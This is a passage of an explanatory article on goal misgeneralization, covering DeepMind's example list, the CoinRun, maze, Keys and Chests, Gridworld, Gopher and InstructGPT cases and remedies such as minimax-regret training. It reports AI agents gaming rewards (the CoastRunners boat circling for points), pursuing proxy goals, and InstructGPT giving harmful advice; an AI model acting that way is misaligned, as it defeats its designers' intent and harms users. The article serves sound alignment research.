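# The Krakovna and DeepMind List of Goal Misgeneralization Examples

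## What is the list, and what qualifies as an example?

Goal misgeneralization is a machine learning failure in which an AI system trained with correct feedback keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. In October 2022, four researchers at the AI laboratory DeepMind announced a public spreadsheet of such cases in a blog post, *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022), and invited anyone who had come across one in AI research to submit it. The post accompanied a technical paper, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which defines the failure and works through several cases. The invitation gave no criteria beyond a short definition, so the paper is the best guide to what belongs on the list.

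In April 2018, four years before the goal misgeneralization list, Victoria Krakovna published a crowdsourced list of examples of specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the objective as written while defeating its purpose. She merged lists that several people had been keeping into a common format, added a submission form, and checked whether each new case fitted the definition or was merely surprising. The list opened with 30 examples and had about 60 by April 2020, when *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) reviewed their causes. Krakovna found that having many examples helped in argument, because people who hear of one case tend to answer that the designers should close that loophole, and that answer is less convincing when there are fifty.

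A list like this can show that goal misgeneralization happens and how many forms it takes, but not how often it happens, because nobody submits systems that generalized as their designers hoped.

### Wrong feedback and ambiguous feedback

Designers train a modern AI system rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. They take a neural network, a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters, and let it act in many situations. They score what it does, and an algorithm shifts the parameters towards whatever scored better. In reinforcement learning, where the system (the "agent") acts in an environment such as a video game, the score is called the reward. Rewards, correct answers and human ratings are all forms of specification, the feedback by which designers tell a system what to do. After training, the system meets situations that differ from those it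 was trained on, a difference called distribution shift. Some shift is almost unavoidable, since no training set covers every situation.

Specification gaming starts with a mistake in the feedback. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the standard example, an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people think the goal of the game is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the others, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would measure that goal well enough. Their agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass for when they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way down the track, but still scored on average 20 percent more than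 human players.

The agent was not mistaken about its reward. Krakovna and colleagues trace the trouble to badly chosen reward shaping, which means rewarding an agent for steps on the way to a goal so that it learns faster. In this case, the intermediate rewards changed which strategy was best. The boat also circled in the same game it had trained on, not in a new situation, and anyone watching only the score would have thought it was doing well.

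In goal misgeneralization, the feedback is correct, but more than one goal would have earned it. *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, a companion post by the DeepMind team, describes the core of the problem as a system pursuing a goal that was correlated with the intended one in training but diverges from it later. The best-known case is an agent in the video game CoinRun that learned to reach a coin and, once researchers had moved the coin, ran to where it used to be. Di Langosco and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, presented that work as the first explicit demonstration of the phenomenon. A better reward would not have helped, because the agent was already rewarded only for reaching the coin. The agent lacked training levels in which going for the coin and going to its usual place led to different results.

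Statisticians and machine-learning researchers call this condition underspecification, meaning that the data are correct but fit more than one solution. Underspecification separates the two lists and changes the remedy. Designers can rewrite the score when it rewards a boat for circling in a lagoon. When an agent learns the wrong goal from a correct score, they have to vary the training situations or influence which of the fitting solutions the system learns.

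Krakovna reduced the distinction to two questions for teaching. The quiz, in Shah and Krakovna's *AGI safety course workbook* from Google DeepMind, sorts failures as follows.

| Kind of failure | Was the training feedback incorrect? | Does the system act competently towards a goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Yes | Yes |
| Goal misgeneralization | No | Yes |
| Capability failure | No | No |

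Students may also reasonably answer "it depends", because the question about feedback can be hard to settle. Reward in a video game is a few lines of code that anyone can inspect, but human ratings can be harder to check. For example, the raters for InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model, might or might not have approved of the harmful answers it later gave.

The word "specification" also has a broader and a narrower sense. In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues used it broadly, to cover the choice of training environment as well as the reward. In that sense, a set of training levels with the coin always in one place is itself a bad specification, which makes the distinction between the lists less clear. The 2022 work depends on the narrower sense, in which a specification is correct if it rewards the right behaviour and penalizes the wrong behaviour wherever it applies. Later work has kept to the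 narrower sense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, treats "goal misspecification" and "goal misgeneralisation" as separate ways a model can acquire goals its developers did not want.

### The definition, step by step

*Goal Misgeneralization* bases its definition on the fact that two complete settings of a network's parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, can score equally well on everything in training yet behave quite differently in situations that training left out. Which one training produces depends partly on inductive bias, the tendency of a model and its training method to settle on one solution among several that fit the data. It also depends partly on luck, since training starts from random parameter values.

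So far this covers every kind of misgeneralization, including cases where a system stops behaving competently. To pick out the cases that involve a goal, the paper defines "capable" and "goal" in terms that an outside observer can check.

A model is capable of a task in some situation if it can be tuned to do the task well there quickly, compared with learning the task from scratch. Tuning may mean a small amount of further training or, for a language model, a better-worded instruction. A system can therefore have a capability that it never displays. For example, a chess program that always picks the move its own evaluation ranks worst would lose every game, but reversing one sign in its code would make it play well, so it counts as capable of winning. The definition sets no threshold for "quickly", so two assessors who allow different amounts of tuning could disagree about the same system.

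A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal, in a given situation, if the model already does well at that goal without any tuning. This definition describes only behaviour, so the network need not represent the goal, want anything, or form anything like a plan. Several goals may fit the same behaviour. The definition therefore requires much less than deception, the worry that draws many people to the subject, in which a hypothetical model has an undesired goal and behaves well in training because it knows that bad behaviour would be penalised.

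Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the new situation, the model is capable of the intended goal, but its behaviour is not consistent with that goal and is consistent with some other goal, called the misgeneralized goal.

The "new situation" can arise even if a system never stops learning. *More examples of goal misgeneralization* argues that whenever a system acts, everything it has met up to then counts as training and the present moment counts as the test. Some people have hoped that continual learning would avoid the problem because designers could keep correcting the system, but they can correct an act only after it happens. That is soon enough for most mistakes, but too late for an act that cannot be undone or that prevents further correction.

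### Three tests for an example

The paper turns the definition into three tests for its own examples, and someone filling in a row of the spreadsheet could apply the same tests.

The system must behave well in training and badly in the new setting. This excludes the boat, which behaved badly from the start, and any system that never learned the task.

In a qualifying example, the system must visibly keep its abilities while it behaves badly. A walking robot that falls over the first time it walks on ice has a capability failure, and so does an agent that spins on the spot when the colours of its game change. Di Langosco and colleagues note that earlier research on distribution shift had mostly looked at such failures, in which the agent does nothing sensible.

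Finally, an observer must be able to attribute a goal to the system in the new setting, meaning some non-trivial task that it does about as well as possible. Without the "non-trivial" restriction, an observer could attribute a goal to any malfunction, because any behaviour perfectly performs the task "do exactly that".

Promising candidates can fail because the model's behavior doesn't show a clear goal. In a discussion of *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, one of the researchers recalled, from memory, an attempt that never reached the paper. The team suspected that a language model which had learned to summarize news articles might pick up the goal of stating real-world facts, and would then invent some when it summarized essays that contained none. The model did sometimes make things up, but the researcher wrote that the overall impression was that "it does weird stuff", with no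 clear goal behind it, and the team left the case out. A less careful contributor could easily have submitted it, because the model did invent facts after the inputs changed, and the suspected goal offered a plausible explanation.

### The flight-booking example

The paper's appendix contains a hypothetical case small enough to check by hand. A system books flights for a customer, Alice, and learns her preferences from her choices. It describes each flight by three numbers: cost, number of stops, and whether the flight goes overnight (1 if it does, 0 if not). It multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results, and books the flight with the highest total.

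Alice's true weights on price, stops and night flights are [−1, −5, −3]. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper on reward design, contains a precursor to this example. It explains that with such weights, Alice likes cheap flights but would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid a night flight. The system, however, has learned the weights [1, −5, 2], which penalize stops exactly as much as hers do but reward higher prices and night flights.

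The following flights show how such a system can get through training. Their prices are invented and kept as small as those of 2018. In each of the three training choices, Alice picks the nonstop flight.

| Choice | Flight | Alice's score | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | **$7, nonstop, day** | −7 | 7 |
| | $6, one stop, day | −11 | 1 |
| Training 2 | **$6, nonstop, night** | −9 | 8 |
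| | $7, one stop, day | −12 | 2 |
| Training 3 | **$8, nonstop, day** | −8 | 8 |
| | $7, one stop, night | −15 | 4 |
| New | $6, nonstop, day | −6 | 6 |
| | $9, nonstop, night | −12 | 11 |

The two sets of weights give very different totals, but the feedback concerns only which flight ranks first. In training, both sets always rank the same flight first (in bold), so the learned weights make no mistakes there. The system then has to choose between two nonstop flights, and it books the $9 night flight instead of the $6 day flight Alice would take. By her own weights, the night flight is worse by 6 points, because the fare is $3 higher and she would have paid another $3 to avoid flying at night.

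Suppose a nonstop flight competes with a one-stop flight at the same time of day. Alice takes the nonstop flight unless it costs over $5 more, while the learned weights favour it unless it costs over $5 less. Both her weights and the learned ones therefore favour the nonstop flight whenever the fares are within $5 of each other, and the system would learn no more from a thousand such choices than from one. When the flights have the same number of stops, the two sets of weights almost never agree. If both are day flights or both are night flights, Alice always prefers the cheaper one, while the learned weights favour the more expensive one. If one is a day flight and the other a night flight, the weights agree only when the day flight costs between $2 and $3 more.

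The case passes all three tests. The system booked well in training and books badly now. It still reads fares, counts stops and finds the flight with the highest total, and correcting two of its three weights would make it serve Alice perfectly, which is about as quick as tuning gets. Its goal can be read directly from the weights, but with a neural network an observer has only the behaviour to go on. One booking would not be enough, because the $9 night flight fits a preference for high fares, a preference for night flights, or both. To tell these apart, the observer would need to see further choices, such as one between a cheap night flight and an expensive day flight.

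*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls the general form of Alice's problem goal-environment ambiguity, in which two goals lead to the same behaviour throughout training but different behaviour outside it. It formally defines goal misgeneralization in a similar way to the 2022 definition, as an agent remaining robustly capable under new conditions but pursuing the wrong goal. It also proves that training in an ambiguous environment may produce such an agent. Whether it does depends on the system's inductive bias, and the proof does not show how likely this is.

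In the 2018 version, Alice makes the mistake herself. She writes the weights by hand, putting −1 on price and −5 on stops, but forgets night flights because her agent never wrongly picked one in training. The next time, it buys the cheaper overnight flight. The agent's behavior is nearly the same as in the 2022 example, but the cause is a flawed specification, so the two must be treated differently if examples are classified by the feedback.

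Mindermann and colleagues also proposed a remedy, which was to ask Alice about flights she would not have chosen. Her preference for the $7 nonstop flight reveals nothing about her view of night flights, but asking her how she would rank two worse options, a $6 overnight flight and an $8 daytime one, reveals a good deal. In simulations with 100 flights and 20 features per flight, questions picked this way often recovered a simulated customer's true preferences in full. The method requires someone to list the features beforehand. Alice can answer a question about night flights because the system records whether a flight is at night. The designers of a neural network that learns from raw images have no such list, and may not know which question to ask until the system has already pursued the wrong goal.

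## What happened in CoinRun?

CoinRun is a video game that researchers built to measure how well trained agents handle levels they have not seen. The agent starts at the left edge of a level and must get past monsters and pits to reach a single coin. Reaching the coin ends the level and earns a reward of 10, which is the only reward in the game. Software generates the layouts, so an agent cannot succeed by memorizing one route. In the standard game, the coin is always at the far right, next to a wall.

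Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps, then tested it in levels where the coin lay at a random spot within reach. The agent reliably collected the coin in the standard levels. When the coin was moved, it still dodged and jumped competently, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level, collecting it only by chance. The team revised and renamed the paper for a 2022 conference. In that version, Di Langosco and colleagues reported the same behaviour across ten training runs that differed only in their random starting conditions.

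For the paper *Goal Misgeneralization*, DeepMind's researchers repeated the experiment using a different training algorithm and a network with memory. They trained agents from 10 random seeds and tested each for 1,000 episodes (attempts at a level). An average reward of 6 out of 10 would mean that the agent got the coin in 60 percent of episodes. Agents trained with the coin at the end of the level scored well when it was there and poorly when it was moved. In the hand-picked videos that accompany the paper, the agent avoids the monsters, reaches the end without the coin and stays there until time runs out.

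### Chance encounters with the coin

The agents' scores in the altered levels were low but well above zero. The coin may have attracted them a little, or they may only have hit some coins by accident while crossing the whole level. To find out, the DeepMind team made the coin invisible and tested the same agents again. If the agents had been steering towards coins, they would now have collected fewer. Their rewards were nearly identical, so seeing the coin had made almost no difference to where they went.

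Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, estimated the accident rate another way. They wrote a script that, without learning, chose at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right. It got the coin in 55.50 percent of levels. An agent trained in the usual way got it in 59.13 percent of 50,000 test levels. Without the script for comparison, that might look like partial success. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent's lead of 3.63 percentage points plausibly comes from its skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. In one level they show, the agent jumps against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin just behind it.

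Di Langosco's team got a less clear result. They also worked out how often an agent would miss a coin it could not see, and they report that their agent missed the visible coin less often than that. The coin may therefore have had some influence on their agent. The two teams used different algorithms and networks, which could explain the difference.

### Go right, or reach the wall?

Running past the coin rules out the intended goal but leaves several others possible. The agent might have learned to keep moving right, to reach the end of the level, or to reach the wall there. In training, these goals all led to the same behavior.

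For the 2022 version of their paper, Koch and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. An agent whose goal was to reach the wall should stop there, or turn back after overshooting. Their agent reached the wall 114 times and ran straight through it every time, which suggests that its goal was to go right rather than to reach the wall.

Two parts of the agent's network fit different goals. The "actor" chooses the moves, and the "critic" estimates how much reward is still to come, which helps to train the actor. The researchers showed the critic 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. When the agent could pass through the wall, the estimate peaked just before it did so. So the critic had learned to assign a high value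 to reaching the wall, while the actor kept moving right, and neither had learned the goal of getting the coin.

The wall test does not fully separate "go right" from "go to the end of the level". *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a 2022 forum post, points out that these goals could lead to different behaviour if the agent did not start at the left edge, or if the level did not end at the right. The conference paper says the result "demonstrates" that the agent learned to move right, but a later version by Di Langosco and colleagues softens this to "suggests". They argue that it is enough to show that some plausible unintended goal exists. That is enough to count CoinRun as an example of goal misgeneralization, but predicting what the agent would do in a new kind of level would require knowing which goal it was.

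There is also the question of whether running right is a goal at all, or only a habit. Di Langosco and colleagues approach it by comparing two explanations of a path τ that a system takes. On one explanation the system is an agent pursuing some reward function R. On the other it is a "device", a fixed rule d that turns each observation into a move. Each explanation gives the path a probability, averaged over all the goals or rules that the observer considers possible, with weights η for how plausible each one is beforehand:

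p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

They define a system as misgeneralizing its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and its paths there are, on average, more probable under the agent explanation. They checked this on a small grid, using paths they scripted. In the table, a smaller number in the middle columns means a more probable path.

| Scripted path | −log p_agent | −log p_device | Probability that it is an agent |
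|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place, path leads to it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, path leads to the old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Unfamiliar start, path wanders at random | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, path leads to the new place | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The method sorts these paths correctly, but the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, and the team did not apply it to CoinRun. Coin counts could not replace the method, because Armstrong and colleagues' script, which is plainly a device, collected nearly as many coins as the trained agent. The CoinRun agent's response to obstacles is better evidence that it has a goal, since it makes whatever jumps a new layout requires to keep moving right.

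### Mazes, keys and chests

The same team ran three more experiments. In the first, an agent learned to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When the team put the cheese elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked inside one of these maze networks. During its training, the cheese could be anywhere in the 5 × 5 squares nearest the corner. They tested it in about 5,000 mazes where the route to the cheese split from the route to the corner, and it reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them. Three measures of distance, including how far the cheese was from the point where the routes split, were enough to predict whether it would in 82.4 percent of cases. Straight-line distance mattered even after they allowed for the number of steps along the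 path, as if cheese that looked close drew the agent more strongly. They conclude that the network has several goals and that the situation determines which it pursues.

The researchers also found where the network tracks the cheese. About halfway through the network are 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers laid out roughly like the maze, and in 11 of them the high values follow the cheese. The researchers replaced the values in those 11 channels with values from a maze that had its cheese somewhere else. This changed the agent's most likely move at the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner split in 40 percent of 200 mazes, compared with 11 percent when the replacement came from a maze with cheese in the same place. Raising just one of the 32,768 numbers often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze. Moving the real cheese worked better, so the network must have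 other ways of tracking it. The network could find the cheese and often did, so describing it as an agent that "goes to the corner" would give the wrong prediction in most of the mazes where the two routes split.

In the second maze experiment, the target was a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so the agent could not rely on its position. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red line instead. The agent chose the gem 89 percent of the time in 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked the way to it. It seemed to have learned to look for colour rather than shape.

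Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to test whether that was right. They noticed that shrinking the picture to the size the agent receives made the lines vanish about half the time and the gems only about a fifth of the time. They redrew both objects to remove this advantage, and most agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when the line was green, many agents preferred it. This is because screens make yellow by mixing red and green. A network receives the red, green and blue parts of a picture separately, so it can learn to find a yellow line through either the red or the green part, and both work perfectly in training. An agent that relies on the green part will then go to a green line and can look as though it is choosing by shape.

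The part an agent relied on varied with the random seed, even when everything else about the training was unchanged. On a plain black background, agents divided about evenly between those that preferred a red line and those that preferred a green one. This preference accounted for only about half of the variation in their choices between the gem and the red line (R² = 0.56), so colour channels don't fully explain those choices. There were also rare exceptions. Of 512 agents trained on a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Testing only a handful of agents would probably have missed it.

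These results bear on why an agent learns one goal rather than another. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* conjectures that training favours simple goals. The idea is that a goal that takes fewer parameters to encode leaves more of them free, so training is more likely to reach some version of it. "Go right" looks simpler than "find the coin". The post offers no experiments but suggests training a few hundred networks and comparing the solutions. Ramanauskas and Şimşek did roughly that, though they compared behaviour rather than parameters, and found that chance can decide between two solutions that are about equally simple.

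In the third experiment, Keys and Chests, no proxy perfectly matches the intended goal. The agent earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys limited how many chests the agent could open, and an agent that concentrated on collecting them did well. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although it needed only half of the keys. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

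### Changing the training levels

The obvious remedy is to move the coin during training. Koch and colleagues trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11 percent of levels. The more often the coin moved in training, the less often the agent ran past it in the test. Most of the improvement came from going from 0 to 2 percent.

Putting the coin out of place in 2 percent of training levels corrected most of the fault, even though the agent had little reward to gain by seeking the coin. If an agent that ignores the coin still picks it up in 59 percent of those levels, the rate that Armstrong and colleagues measured, it loses at most 0.8 percent of the available reward.

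The DeepMind team varied the coin's position differently, by widening the stretch at the right-hand end of the level in which it could appear. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20 percent of the level went on to collect coins anywhere in it. In training, running to the wall no longer earned as much reward as seeking the coin, because an agent that ran to the wall would sometimes miss the coin and get nothing. An agent that looked for coins only near the end would have done just as well in the training levels, but the agents did not learn that rule, so here the inductive bias of the network and its training favored the goal the designers intended.

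The maze agents needed more variety in training than the CoinRun agents did. Di Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear in a larger and larger square around the corner, and the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the square was quite large. There is no reason to expect the 2 percent figure from CoinRun to carry over to other tasks.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why a small share of levels that distinguish the two goals may not be enough. Suppose the best possible score in any level is 1, and a share α of the training levels distinguishes the goals. An agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses at most 1 in each of these levels and nothing in the others, so its average score is at most α below the best. Real training stops within some small distance ε of the best score, so if α is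 no larger than ε, it can stop at the wrong goal. In their simplified versions of the cheese maze and Keys and Chests, ordinary training produced agents that pursued the wrong goal until about 10 percent of levels distinguished the goals. In a third game, where a mouse had to learn to go for cheese rather than the dish it usually lay on, 1 percent was enough.

To prevent goal misgeneralization, Abdel Sadek and colleagues choose training levels by regret, the gap between the best possible score in a level and the score the agent gets. A second program looks for levels where the regret is high and gives the agent more of them. An agent that runs to the corner has high regret wherever the cheese is somewhere else, so it soon trains on many such levels. The researchers prove that an agent within ε of the best on this measure falls at most ε short on any mix of levels the program could have chosen.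 With the strongest version of their method, agents pursued the right goal in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished it from the wrong one.

That version used the exact best possible score for each level, which designers seldom know. When the program instead estimated that score from the highest the agent had reached in the level, the same method did worse in Keys and Chests than ordinary training. Agents rarely score well by luck in levels with few chests, so the program underestimated the regret in the levels that mattered. The method also needs a correct reward in the unusual levels and some way of producing those levels, because it can only select levels that have been generated.

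Armstrong and colleagues tried to solve the problem without rewarded examples of the new situation. After ordinary training, their agent moved through 50 levels with displaced coins, without reward, and recorded what it saw. An algorithm called ACE compared these pictures with those from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one that fitted reaching the right-hand end and one that fitted getting the coin. An agent that pursued the average of the two got the coin in 65.42 percent of test levels. When a person looked at a sample picture for each candidate and picked the coin, the agent trained a little further on that reward and reached 71.70 percent. Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, keeps the algorithm proprietary, which makes the result hard for others to check. The paper also gives no score for an agent trained with real rewards on displaced coins, so it is unclear how many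 of the coins in the remaining 28 percent of levels a better agent could have collected.

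## What do the other well-documented examples show?

In CoinRun and the mazes, researchers moved an object after training, and the agent went to the wrong place. In the other cases in *Goal Misgeneralization*, two agents change their surroundings until their old behaviour no longer works, and a language model learns the wrong goal from ten examples in a prompt.

| Case | Intended goal | Misgeneralized goal | New situation |
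|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural transmission | Visit spheres in the rewarded order | Follow the partner | The partner takes a wrong order |
| Monster Gridworld | Collect apples and avoid monsters | Collect apples and shields | The monsters are gone |
| Tree Gridworld | Fell trees sustainably | Fell trees as fast as possible | Few trees are left |
| Evaluating expressions | Find the value with as few questions as possible | Ask a question, then find the value | Nothing is unknown |
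| InstructGPT (possible case) | Be helpful, truthful and harmless | Be informative, even when that is harmful | A user asks for help with something harmful |

### An agent that follows the wrong guide

In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022) set out to build an agent that could learn a task by watching another player. In their simulated world, the agent has to visit coloured spheres on bumpy ground in a cyclic order that changes between episodes. It earns a point for the first sphere it visits and for each later one in the right order, and loses a point for each one out of order. The agent isn't told the order, and with five spheres a guess at the whole cycle is right one time in 12. In training, however, a scripted expert bot that knew the order was often present, though it disappeared at unpredictable moments.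 The agent did best by following the bot and remembering its route.

*Goal Misgeneralization* pairs the trained agent with an "anti-expert", a bot that always goes to a wrong sphere next. The agent followed the bot, kept losing points, and finished far below the score for random movement, which is usually 0 or 1. The agent's inputs include its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to notice the problem. Recovering would also have been easy. Under the rules, a wrong sphere counts as a fresh start and the order can run in either direction. Two of the other four spheres are then correct, so an agent that picked one at random would be right half the time.

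When the team instead turned the same agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. This is a capability failure, and a stuck agent loses far fewer points than one that competently keeps following a bad guide.

It is less clear whether the agent could have done what its designers wanted. The 2022 definition requires a model to be capable of the intended goal in the new situation, which here means working out the order by trial and error. *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, a later journal version of the study, reports that the agent cannot solve the task with no bot present. But when Bhoopchand and colleagues trained an agent only in a small, flat world with four spheres, it learned to follow the bot, then to remember the route, and finally to test orders by itself. So a follower can learn to experiment, though these results do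 not show how much extra training the agent in the anti-expert test would have needed. Di Langosco and colleagues do not require a model to be capable of the intended goal, so the case meets their definition whether or not the agent was.

The agent's builders also wanted something that its reward did not mention. They were trying to produce imitation, and they measured it with this formula:

CT = ½ (A_full − A_solo) / E + ½ (A_half − A_solo) / E

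E is the expert's score, and the three A terms are the agent's scores when the expert is present throughout, absent throughout, and present only for the first half. On this measure, an agent that follows perfectly but remembers nothing scores about 0.75, one that also remembers the route scores about 1, and one that solves the task without help scores about 0. During training, software used the measure to set the difficulty, making the worlds larger and rougher as the agent improved. In a simpler experiment, adjusting only the world's size in this way was enough to keep the agent from reaching the stage of experimenting alone. The network was also trained to predict where the bot was. The reward was correct, since it depended only on the spheres, but much of the rest of the training encouraged the agent to rely on the bot.

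Bhoopchand and colleagues noticed the failure themselves. In one test, the bot took a wrong route and then vanished, and the agent kept repeating that route alone. They called this unsurprising, because the agent had encountered only near-perfect experts. The agent could still succeed by following a bot when half of the bot's movements were random, but that bot was still heading for the right spheres. They suggested training with a variety of experts, including some with other objectives, so that the agent would learn which experts to copy.

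### Agents that change their own surroundings

In Monster Gridworld, an agent moves around a 14 × 14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gains a point for each apple it collects and loses a point when a monster catches it. If the agent has a shield, it loses no point, and the monster and the shield both disappear. Collecting shields earns no points, so the best policy is to concentrate on shields while there are monsters and on apples afterwards.

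The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested all of them for 200 steps. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so the agents with the shortest training rarely saw a grid without them. In the longer test, these agents often destroyed every monster but kept collecting shields they no longer needed, so they got fewer apples. Agents trained for 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained for 200. Once the monsters were gone, they picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random. For each training length, the researchers did ten runs, discarded the best and worst, and averaged the other eight.

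The only change to the game between training and test was that it ran longer. The agents created the unfamiliar situation themselves by being good at destroying monsters. The short episodes contained evidence against the wrong goal, because the agents ate some apples and never earned a point for a shield. But overvaluing shields reduced their reward only slightly in those episodes, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues showed that ordinary training can result in a wrong goal when the loss of reward in training is small enough.

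The case fits the paper's third test, an attributable goal, less well than CoinRun does, because it is hard to name a task that the agents with short training do about as well as possible. They still took apples, but they took fewer apples and more shields than the other agents. The researchers place these agents' goal somewhere between "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields while there are monsters".

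Tree Gridworld removes the line between training and test altogether. An agent earns a point for each tree it fells on a 10 × 10 grid, and it goes on learning for as long as it acts. The grid never resets. New trees appear with a probability that depends on n, the number still standing:

r = max(r_min, r_max × log(1 + n) / log(1 + n_max))

The researchers set r_max to 0.3, n_max to 10 and r_min to one in a million. With those values, cutting down the last tree is far worse than cutting down any other.

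| Trees standing | Chance of a new tree at each step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.288 | 3.5 steps |
| 5 | 0.224 | 4.5 steps |
| 1 | 0.087 | 11.5 steps |
| 0 | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 steps |

At first the agent moved at random and hardly felled any trees, so there were usually ten. Its reward rose as it got better at felling, so its experience up to that point fitted both "fell trees sustainably" and "fell trees as fast as possible". It then cleared most of its grids completely and received almost no reward for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave trees alone when there were six or fewer and to fell them readily when there were seven or more, and the number of trees recovered.

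Continual learning corrected the agent's behaviour only when the trees could grow back. The agent was learning from 256 copies of the grid at once, so even if every copy were bare, a tree would grow back in one of them about every 3,900 steps. With r_min set to zero, the trees never came back and the agent never recovered.

It is debatable whether the agent had a wrong goal or simply did not know how trees grow. Di Langosco and colleagues suggest that in reinforcement learning, capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works, and goals to the reward function. The agent had never seen a bare grid, so it did not know that a bare grid stays bare. By their division, that looks more like a gap in its capabilities. DeepMind's definition depends instead on how quickly the agent could be tuned to do better. The agent's slow recovery does not show whether tuning would be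 quick, because an agent on a bare grid has almost nothing to learn from.

### A goal learned from ten examples

One example without reinforcement learning involves Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind in 2021. The researchers wrote a prompt that described a computer system for evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3 and included ten worked examples. Each example had exactly two unknowns, and the system asked for both values before giving the answer. Prompting doesn't change a model's parameters, so these ten examples were the only training for the task. The researchers then tested expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number of unknowns, and measured how likely the model was to continue with a question or an answer.

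With one or three unknowns, Gopher usually asked for the values it needed and then answered. With none, it still asked a question first. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" and, once told, answered 8. The opening lines of the prompt describe a system that gives the value when it knows all the variables, so the instructions distinguished the two goals even though the examples did not.

Gopher was not merely copying the pattern of two questions and an answer, since that would have gone wrong with one unknown and with three. But it may have learned only to open with a question. The first reply in all ten examples was a question, so a model with that habit would behave just like one with the goal of asking before answering. Gopher also made an arithmetic error, giving 6 + u as −4 after being told that u was −4. The result dates from 2022 and is no guide to how current models would respond to the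 same prompt, but it shows that this kind of failure can occur without any reward or change to a network's parameters.

### Was InstructGPT's feedback correct?

OpenAI trained InstructGPT to be helpful, truthful and harmless, using people's rankings of its answers. It still gave detailed advice to a user who asked for help with a petty crime. The DeepMind team suspected that training had consisted mostly of innocent questions, for which "give an informative answer" worked as well as the intended goal. But they list the case only as a possible example, because they could not establish that the training feedback was correct.

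The doubt comes from the raters' instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on the model, describes a team of about 40 contractors who wrote sample answers and ranked the model's attempts. During training, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness first when it conflicted with truthfulness or harmlessness. For the final evaluation, it told them to put those two first, "since this is what we really care about". A rater who applied the training instruction strictly would have preferred the harmful answer. If raters did so, the model did what its feedback rewarded, and the example belongs on the specification gaming list.

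The classification therefore depends on whether the raters would have ranked a polite refusal higher than the model's answer. If so, the case is goal misgeneralization. One of InstructGPT's authors told the DeepMind team that the raters were probably divided, with some preferring harmful answers and others marking them down. This is plausible because the raters agreed only 72.6 percent of the time across all kinds of requests. If they were divided, neither label fits well.

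Even unanimous raters would not have settled how to classify this example, because InstructGPT did not learn directly from their rankings in its last stage of training. OpenAI trained a separate network, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer, and used its scores as the reward. In one experiment, such models correctly predicted 72.4 percent of the preferences of the raters whose rankings they were trained on. If the reward model scored a harmful answer above a refusal that every rater preferred, InstructGPT still received wrong feedback. The DeepMind researchers expect classification to become harder as systems grow more complicated, because it will be harder to analyse the feedback a system received and to judge what feedback other behaviour would have received.

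### Does an image classifier have a goal?

*Goal Misgeneralization* also reinterprets several older results about image classifiers. A skin lesion classifier was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler. A pneumonia classifier gave more positive diagnoses for X-rays from hospitals with sicker patients. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, but all the wolf pictures had snow in them, and it labelled any animal in snow a wolf.

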